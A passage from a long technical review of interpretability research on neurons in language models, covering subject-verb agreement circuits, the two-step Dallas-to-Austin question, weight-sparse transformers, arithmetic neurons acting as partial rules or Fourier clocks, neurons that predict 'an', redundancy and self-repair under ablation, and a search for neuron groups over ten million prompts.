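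The automated labels often left out grammar. Arora and colleagues concluded from the top examples for neuron 12056 in layer 19 that it fires negatively on plural subjects such as "they", but its label for negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts". Someone with only the labels would have had trouble seeing what this part of the circuit does.

### From Dallas to Austin

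To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found evidence of these two steps in Claude Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to replace feed-forward layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

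They scored neurons by their effect on the sum of the five highest logits and kept those responsible for at least 0.5 percent of it. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these turned up in every dataset and at many positions, and seemed to be always active. That left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

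| Group | Neurons | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | responds to the idea of a capital |
| State | 6 | responds to the idea of a state |
| Dallas | 2 | responds to Dallas and other places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | represents the intermediate answer |
| Say a capital | 4 | promotes the names of capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | promotes "Austin" |

Next they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. The model's top answer changed for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but not Texas's. We would expect this if the group's two neurons supplied the intermediate step, Texas, and other neurons supplied the instruction to name a capital. A stronger test would be to activate another state's neurons instead and check whether the model names that state's capital.

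Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, to somewhere between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the dataset. Not every relation has such a neuron. When Arora and colleagues asked for opposites in nine languages, they found neurons for particular languages and concepts, but none that encoded "opposite" throughout.

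The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of those traced, and picking them by their descriptions favours a tidy story. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, removed this choice by grouping the neurons automatically. Their method puts neurons together if they depend on the same input tokens and affect the output in the same way. Language models then write the labels. For the Dallas question, they zeroed one group at a time:

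| Group zeroed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" has a probability of 96.5% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%; "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| First token of a capital city | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Against southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The third row is the clearest sign that the model works in two steps, because it gives the intermediate answer without the neurons for capitals. In the second row, "Austin" remains the most probable answer, so other neurons or attention must also carry information about Texas. Zeroing most of the other groups had little effect.

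Claude and Llama gave strikingly similar groups, but part of the similarity may come from the transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many features of single-layer transcoders closely match individual neurons. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40 percent of the circuit for all but one of the transcoders tested. If cross-layer transcoders behave similarly, the two methods were often finding the same kind of unit.

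### What the circuits leave unexplained

The agreement circuit explains only part of the next-word prediction. After "The parents", the logit difference compares "are" with "is" and ignores every other token. Neurons that make a verb likely in the first place could be equally active after "The parent", so they would score close to zero, and replacing them with their averages would hardly change them. A circuit could therefore have perfect faithfulness even if the model running on it gave some third word a higher probability than both verb forms. Faithfulness also uses averages over the test sentences, so a circuit can score 1 even if its logit difference is too large on some sentences and too small on others.

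Template sentences also make it more likely that the same neurons will matter each time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five other models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it defined the circuit as the top 10 percent of neurons by attribution score. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of an example's circuit. For most tasks, zeroing these recurring neurons did much more damage than zeroing the same number of random ones, and it hurt their own task far more than the others.

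The scoring method also mattered a great deal. RelP and a version of integrated gradients produced different neuron circuits for the same task, and only 16 percent of the neurons in at least one circuit were in both. At most one of the circuits can be the full set of neurons that matter, and we can't tell which from a good faithfulness score, because different sets can score well.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct list of 200 neurons is too long for most people to understand. The connections are even harder to understand. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent.

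A language model and an expert each described the eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. The model's descriptions predicted how the groups depended on the input about as well as the expert's did (0.774 against 0.779, where 1 is perfect), and they predicted the groups' effects on the output better (0.812 against 0.648).

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a less artificial prompt, in which a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills. The model sometimes advises taking them all at once. Without intervention, 28 percent of replies gave harmful advice. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88 percent, though incoherent replies also rose from 5 to 21 percent. A small group of neurons can therefore have a large effect outside fixed templates, but it is far from fully explaining the reply.

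### Training a model to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the model so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss.

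One of these tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections (reading from or writing to the residual stream counts as a separate node). One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. A person can follow this explanation in full, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

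In another circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list with two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models that yield these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser without enlarging it also makes its predictions worse. But more of a sparse model can be interpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary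 models.

A small, readable circuit can still be wrong about how the model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most of the tasks tried, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had never learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes. With enough components to choose from, a search can find some whose removal happens to produce the desired answer.

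Another researcher, commenting on the essay, suspects that something similar affects recent work on neurons, but hasn't checked. The circuits for agreement should be less vulnerable, because Arora and colleagues rank the neurons once and keep the highest, whereas pruning searches directly for a combination that does well on the task. Drori expects circuits found by attribution to be more faithful for the same reason. The commenter proposes a stricter test than removing everything outside the circuit at once, which is ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the outside components and checking whether the prediction holds each time.

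## Arithmetic: neurons that each contribute a partial rule

After "226-68=", a model has to pick 158 out of about a thousand numbers. One neuron can help by raising the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, or of all numbers ending in 8, while other neurons narrow the choice. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics". In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the computation for addition to just 28 neurons.

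### Choosing neurons by their effect

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. Their prompts combine two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operations. Llama-3-8B answers 84 to 97 percent of the prompts correctly, depending on the operation, and the search used only the correctly answered ones.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, "=". A simple classifier can read the answer there only from layer 16 on, so the search covered the neurons at that token in the last 16 layers. To score a neuron, the experimenters ran a prompt such as "226-68=" but replaced the neuron's activation with its value on another prompt, such as "21+17=". If r is the right answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the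 swap, the neuron's effect is

½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

Both terms are relative changes, so the score can be high even if the answer doesn't change. A swap that raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.01 percent adds 4.5 to the score, while one that halves the probability of 158 adds only 0.5.

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 neurons with the highest average effect in each of 16 layers, a total of 3,200 neurons, or about 1.4 percent of those in the layers. The model still computed the answers when they set the other neurons in these layers to their average values.

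### Sorting neurons by rule

From plots of the neurons' activations, they identified five types of rule:

- range: a number in the prompt, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180;
- remainder: one of these numbers leaves a certain remainder, such as 0 when divided by 8;
- digit pattern: one of these numbers has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place;
- identical operands: the two numbers in the prompt are equal;
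- multiple results: the result of a division belongs to a small set, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

To match a neuron to a rule, an algorithm lists the prompts that fit the rule and the same number of prompts that activate the neuron most. If the lists overlap by at least 60 percent, the algorithm assigns the rule to the neuron. For rules about the result, it first multiplies each activation by the correct answer's score in the neuron's vocabulary projection, so the neuron has to promote the answer as well as respond to the prompt.

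This procedure labelled 91 percent of the neurons, many of them with more than one rule. But the 60 percent threshold is lenient for broad rules. About half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron that ignored parity would still overlap with that rule by about 50 percent. For a rule about a number's last digit, the chance overlap is only 10 percent. The labelling rate also depends on which rules are available. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, used the same matching method with only three types of rule, for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of a sum, and could label just 66 of 320 important neurons.

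Some neurons respond to the numbers in the prompt without promoting plausible answers. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 responds to small numbers, but the numbers it promotes most (922, 169 and 322) have no obvious connection to them. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information to later layers.

### How weak rules single out 158

Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits it. The first two rules in the table match neurons that Nikankin and colleagues show for this prompt. The third rule and the value of 5 are invented.

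| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 157 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 258 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 148 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each rule alone leaves 158 tied with at least 30 other numbers, but 158 is the only number from 0 to 999 that fits all three. If all 1,000 numbers start with equal logits, the three rules together give 158 a probability of 87 percent. Without the tens-digit rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178 at 26 percent each.

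Now suppose five neurons carry out each rule, and each neuron adds 1. Removing one of the tens-digit neurons lowers the probability of 158 only from 87 to 85 percent, so ablating neurons one at a time would again understate the group's importance.

### Removing the rules that apply

Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time, then compared accuracy on prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on prompts that didn't. Accuracy averaged 95 percent before ablation. The table shows the average across rules after ablation.

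| Operation | Prompts that fit the rule | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The model still answers many prompts correctly without one of the rules, presumably because the remaining rules are often enough. The next experiment therefore removed several rules at once. For each prompt, the experimenters found the rules that fitted its numbers and correct answer, and zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy dropped much further than when they zeroed equally many neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

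This control is stronger than the usual random neurons, because the control neurons also matter for arithmetic. But the result is partly guaranteed, since a neuron is labeled with a result rule only if it promotes the right answer. The experiment shows that these small contributions together determine the answer. It doesn't show that "150 to 180" is the best description of any one neuron. The experimenters also had to know the right answer to choose which neurons to remove.

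Counting the applicable neurons wouldn't show whether the model will answer correctly. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit.

Du and colleagues went further and predicted specific wrong answers. Zeroing their 320 neurons cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0 to 0.3 percent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 percent. To change only the last digit of an answer, say from 6 to 7, they then zeroed the 50 neurons most closely tied to the old digit and set the 50 neurons most closely tied to the new digit to their average activations for that digit. The intervention worked in 81 percent of cases. This result is better evidence for partial rules than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage could make a model fail, but few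 would change only the last digit to the chosen one.

The same neurons also seem to work across different wordings. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the search with word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from differences in how these neurons activate, not from using different neurons. But the copied activations come from a run that had already found the answer, so they may simply supply the answer. The error could still have started earlier, for example if attention brought the wrong numbers to the last token. Only 54 percent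 of the shared addition neurons were labeled with exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and for the other operations the figure was 20 to 25 percent.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sums of numbers up to 100 and questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For each task, they first looked in the residual stream for a subspace, or small set of directions, that holds the answer.

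Let h be the stream on one prompt and h′ the stream on another, and let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The experimenters replaced h with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

which copies the second prompt's values along the chosen directions and leaves everything else in h unchanged. Training adjusted R, but not the model, until this swap made the model give the second prompt's answer. It took 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition, out of 4,096. Right after the feed-forward part of layer 18, the swap worked on 85 to 98 percent of new pairs, depending on the task.

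Feucht and colleagues then calculated how much of each layer 18 neuron's output vector v lies in the answer subspace, |Rᵀv| / |v|. For addition, a random vector would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 scored above 0.4, a cutoff chosen by eye. All but one of the neurons that passed for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 zeroed | All others in layer 18 zeroed | Chance |
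|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |

The selection used only output vectors and the learned subspace, so it didn't guarantee these results. The results show that the 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute too. When only the 28 remain in the layer, most of the new addition errors involve two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff excluded some neurons that matter for large sums.

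To find the month six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8 and add 6 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. Someone trying to explain "February" by looking only for neurons about months would miss the addition. Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February, or why the model numbers weekdays oddly, with Monday as 5 instead of 1.

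### Neurons as hands on several clocks

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. The distance between peaks is the neuron's Fourier period, which is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24.

We can picture each period T as a clock face with T positions, where a number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. Neurons with the same period write to the same clock, a pair of directions in the residual stream, and groups with different periods write in perpendicular directions. On the prompt "four hours after 18:00", each group's output vectors, scaled by their activations, add up to an arrow that points roughly to the position of 22. That position is shared with 2, 42, 62 and 82 on the 20-position clock and with 72 on the 50-position clock, so 22 is the only number below 100 that fits both.

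A 100-position clock could identify the number by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 180° on the 2-position clock. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just the two neurons with a period of 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which are odd if the answer is even.

Gated neurons are well suited to this kind of addition. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 read one number mainly with the gate vector and the other mainly with the input vector. Suppose the two sides follow cos x and cos y, where x and y are the numbers' angles on a clock. Ignoring the bend in the Swish curve, the neuron multiplies them:

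cos x × cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

The first term depends on the angle of the sum, which neither side has alone. In this idealised version, no single neuron adds the two numbers, because another neuron has to cancel the second term. That neuron could compute sin x × sin y = ½ cos(x − y) − ½ cos(x + y) and write in the opposite direction.

### Rules or clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add with an algorithm that rotates numbers on such circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

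The two descriptions often fit the same neuron. A neuron with a period of 10 that peaks at 8, 18 and 28 follows a digit rule, and one with a period of 2 follows a parity rule. A slow wave looks like a range rule if the prompts cover only one of its peaks. The digit-changing experiment supports this overlap. Du and colleagues could change a final 0 to a 9 in 93 percent of cases, but to a 5 in only 37 percent. This fits a 10-position clock, where 0 is next to 9 and opposite 5. It would be strange if the neurons arranged digits along a line, where 0 is closer to 5 than to 9.

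The clocks don't explain every arithmetic neuron. Nikankin and colleagues also found a subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 and a multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, but none of the clocks in layer 18 has a period of 8 or 13. The two studies also look at different stages of the calculation. Layer 18 computes the sum, and later neurons can turn it into scores for particular tokens. For example, neuron 9208 in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B promotes the numbers 250 to 259 more than any others.

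The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons apply independent rules or jointly set the angle of an arrow. Removing one neuron would mainly shrink the right answer's lead if the rules are independent. If the neurons set the angle together, it should also turn the arrow towards particular wrong numbers. Removing the neurons one at a time and recording which wrong answers gain would help decide between these accounts.

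The counts of 3,200 and 28 neurons are compatible because they come from different experiments. Nikankin and colleagues replaced all but 3,200 neurons across 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues kept 28 in one layer and left the other 31 layers intact. Shilov and colleagues recovered 61 to 93 percent of those 28 by ranking neurons by activation times gradient, so the group doesn't depend entirely on Feucht and colleagues' search method.

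### What a single activation reveals

Knowing only that the "150 to 180" neuron was highly active would leave 31 candidates. If a neuron with a period of 10 has an activation that follows cos(36° × n), the activation is 0.31 for numbers ending in 2 or 8, so knowing that exact value would still leave 200 of the 1,000 possible answers.

Low activations are informative too. A neuron that follows cos(18° × n) has an activation of zero only when the sum ends in 5. An activation of zero therefore narrows the answer to a tenth of the candidates, but a list of the most active neurons would leave this neuron out. The sign of an activation also matters. Neuron 1712, which responds to even sums, always has a negative activation. Reversing the signs of all 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition to 3.0 percent, compared with 24.1 percent after zeroing them.

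Du and colleagues used a linear classifier to identify each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons, with over 90 percent accuracy. The answer can therefore be recovered from the group by someone who has every activation, including the small ones, and knows how to weight them.

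## Choosing words after "an", and the search for small groups of neurons

To write "an apple", a model has to choose "an" over "a" before it produces the noun, and then continue with a word that starts with a vowel sound. Both choices are much simpler than arithmetic, so it is easier to check how much a few neurons explain them.

### A neuron that promotes "an"

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons, chooses between "a" and "an". They struggled to find a prompt that made the model predict "an", and settled on one that describes picking a pear from a pear tree and ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives "an" a probability of 64 percent after this prompt, but "a" becomes more likely than "an" if "lemon" replaces "apple".

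They ran the lemon prompt and restored one part of the model at a time to its state on the apple prompt. If d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the share of the difference that a restored part recovers is

recovery = (d after restoring − d on lemon) / (d on apple − d on lemon)

Restoring the whole feed-forward part of layer 31 recovered 49 percent, and restoring only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50 percent. The layer's other 5,119 neurons therefore added nothing to the recovery on balance. If d were 1 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, restoring this one activation would bring d to 0, making the two articles equally likely.

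That result covers a single prompt, so Miller and Neo also recorded the neuron's activation on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and when the activation exceeded about 10, "an" was nearly always the top prediction. The neuron's output vector also has a larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than any other neuron's. But they never ablated the neuron, and other neurons promote "an" too, so we don't know how often GPT-2's prediction of "an" depends on this one.

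They then searched for other neuron-token pairs. Some neurons promote several related tokens, such as one that promotes both "though" and "however". *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) calls such neurons next-token neurons and uses them to study attention. For example, if an attention head's output aligns with the input vector of the "go" neuron, the head helps to predict "go", and the prompts where this happens indicate what the head responds to.

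### How the model anticipates the noun

Neuron 892 partly strengthens an existing signal for "an", so it doesn't explain how GPT-2 detects that a vowel is coming. Its input vector also lines up with the embedding of "an", so it responds partly to a signal for "an" already in the residual stream. Miller and Neo described it as at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron and found no single earlier layer mainly responsible for activating it.

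In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoder features instead of neurons to look for the earlier steps in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model already has active features for "accountant". Zeroing such features made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five on prompts where a model had failed made "an" more probable. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features seem to work largely through later features that promote an article. Of the five models they traced, only the largest chose "an" reliably, and those with under 2 billion parameters always chose "a".

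The model also needs to represent how the expected word sounds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained a classifier on the token embeddings of each of three small models to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound. They trained it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly for the three models.

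The classifier relied on a single direction in the embeddings, and a second classifier did no better than chance once Kim and Lee removed that direction. They also invented tokens that differed only along this direction, and the models' preference moved from "a" to "an" as the value along it changed. A memorised list of nouns can't explain this, because the models had never seen the tokens. These studies used different models, though, so they don't trace the full mechanism in any single model.

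### Six neurons after "an"

The word after "an" should start with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote such words, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is normally "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

To see how often the group matters, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the group had passed their tests on those prompts. They intervened only at the final token. Four neurons in these layers score highly on a large share of all prompts, and the last two tests below left these "always on" neurons active.

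| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All in the six layers except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All in the six layers except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

A KL divergence of 4.99 means that the tokens the model normally expects become about 147 times less probable, on a weighted geometric average, compared with only about 1.05 times at 0.053. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers therefore had nearly the same effect as all of them on a typical prompt. Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect.

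Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers, possibly because some of the remaining neurons promote words that start with consonants, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six had little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the phrase itself makes "example" likely.

The group explains a preference for one class of words, but not the choice of "essential" over "important". That choice depends on attention and the other 26 layers, which ran as usual throughout. The task is also easier than choosing "an", because the word that triggers the rule is the current token.

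### Every combination of the six

Six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 possible subsets, few enough to test all of them. Shilov and colleagues tested each subset on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. Each time, they kept the subset and, again, the four always-on neurons, and zeroed all the other neurons in the six layers.

| Members of the group kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
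| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| All except those two and 14182 (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| Only 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 | about 0.2 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only neuron 11888 closes 86 percent of the gap between keeping none of the group and keeping all of it, but removing it from the full group changes the divergence by at most 0.01.

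A sum can behave this way when it passes through a curve that levels off. Suppose the six neurons add 5, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the log-odds of a word that starts with a vowel, and everything else contributes −3. With all six, the log-odds are 11 and the probability is above 99.99 percent. Without the strongest neuron, the log-odds are 6 and the probability is still 99.8 percent. With only the strongest neuron, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 88 percent. With none of the six, the log-odds are −3 and the probability is 5 percent. The strongest neuron adds 5 to the log-odds whether or not the other five are present, but it changes the probability substantially only when they are missing.

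Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". But the neurons may not be independent, because they are in different layers and an early one could also activate a later one. The subset test doesn't separate that effect from simple addition.

Ablating the neurons one at a time would miss all six. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares this problem to a case from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and also switching a component on where it is normally off. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. The "an" group comes close, although no single member fully restores the prediction.

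Other groups have no such spare capacity. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from removing one neuron is therefore good evidence that the neuron matters, but a neuron can matter even if removing it has little effect.

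### When other components compensate

After some neurons in a redundant group are removed, the rest can keep working as before, whereas in self-repair, later components change their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the original top token.

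Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit, so removing an attention layer that had added 2.0 would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units, so exposure to missing units during training can't explain the compensation.

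Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text. The models usually made up for only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of this repair was a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges the remaining logits. This offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.

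Individual neurons accounted for some of the remaining compensation. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of a particular head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested, though the neuron differed between prompts.

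According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, nothing switches on to make a repair. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their activations on one statement towards their activations on its opposite, and measured how much later units contributed to the verdict. The contribution of a typical unit followed a straight line:

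E(λ) = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they carry the opposite verdict. A unit with b = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the normal model, which opposes the verdict, but +0.5 when λ is 0. If a unit were a backup that activated only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first as λ fell, and then rise. Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

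On this account, the later unit always acts as a counterweight, and ablation only reveals this. The evidence is good for this task, but it comes from one kind of question and from units chosen because their vocabulary projections contained words about truth or falsity.

Zero ablation also has a problem under the same framework. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero moves it four times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does. Shilov and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their divergences may partly reflect unusual inputs to later layers. Later layers could also have compensated when one of the six neurons was missing, which would look like redundancy within the group in the subset test.

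### Searching ten million prompts

Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can test every pair, let alone every group of six. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts, without deciding in advance which behaviours to study.

They ran the model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia, mathematical web pages and some smaller collections. At each prompt's last token, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the top token's log-probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. This score estimates the effect of removing one neuron while keeping the others, so it should be low for a redundant neuron. The search can still find such neurons because it keeps five per layer however low their scores are.

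Next, Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that appeared on these lists together more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on the lists for 100,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a typical variation of about 32. If they appear together on 1,300, the excess is more than nine times that variation. To link two neurons, Shilov and colleagues required a score of at least 8 on a scale of this kind and at least five shared prompts. Without the correction for chance, neurons that matter on many prompts would be linked to almost everything.

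The Leiden algorithm then divided the network of links into groups. It keeps neurons together if, roughly, the average link between them is stronger than a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold gives smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues used six thresholds and pooled the results. They removed 17 always-on neurons, which had made the lists on more than 20 percent of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

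Finally, they tested the groups on ten million new prompts. A group passed the test on a prompt if it was necessary and sufficient there and its layers were necessary too. It could pass using all of its layers or any unbroken run from its list of layers, so a group in six layers had 21 chances to pass on each prompt, and some passes could be luck.

### What the groups cover

At least one group passed the tests on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. A single group passed for at least four layers together on 8.7 percent of prompts, and for at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer were enough for 6.7 percent of prompts. The tests cover only a group's own layers, so the 10.3 percent is not the share of predictions that small groups fully explain.

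A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by what they do. The middle column gives each type's share of the prompts these groups covered.

| Type of behaviour | Share of covered prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
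| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

One group of six neurons promotes "each" when "other" will follow, but not in other contexts. Another group, of two neurons, suppresses the word "fractions". Removing them raises the word's probability from 21 to 74 percent on one prompt. A group of 42 supports multiplication. When Shilov and colleagues removed it, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

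Most of the coverage comes from set phrases, layout and local grammar. Retrieval and computation, which include recalling facts and doing arithmetic, account for under 0.2 percent of all the new prompts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, but mislabelling would have to be very common to change this overall result.

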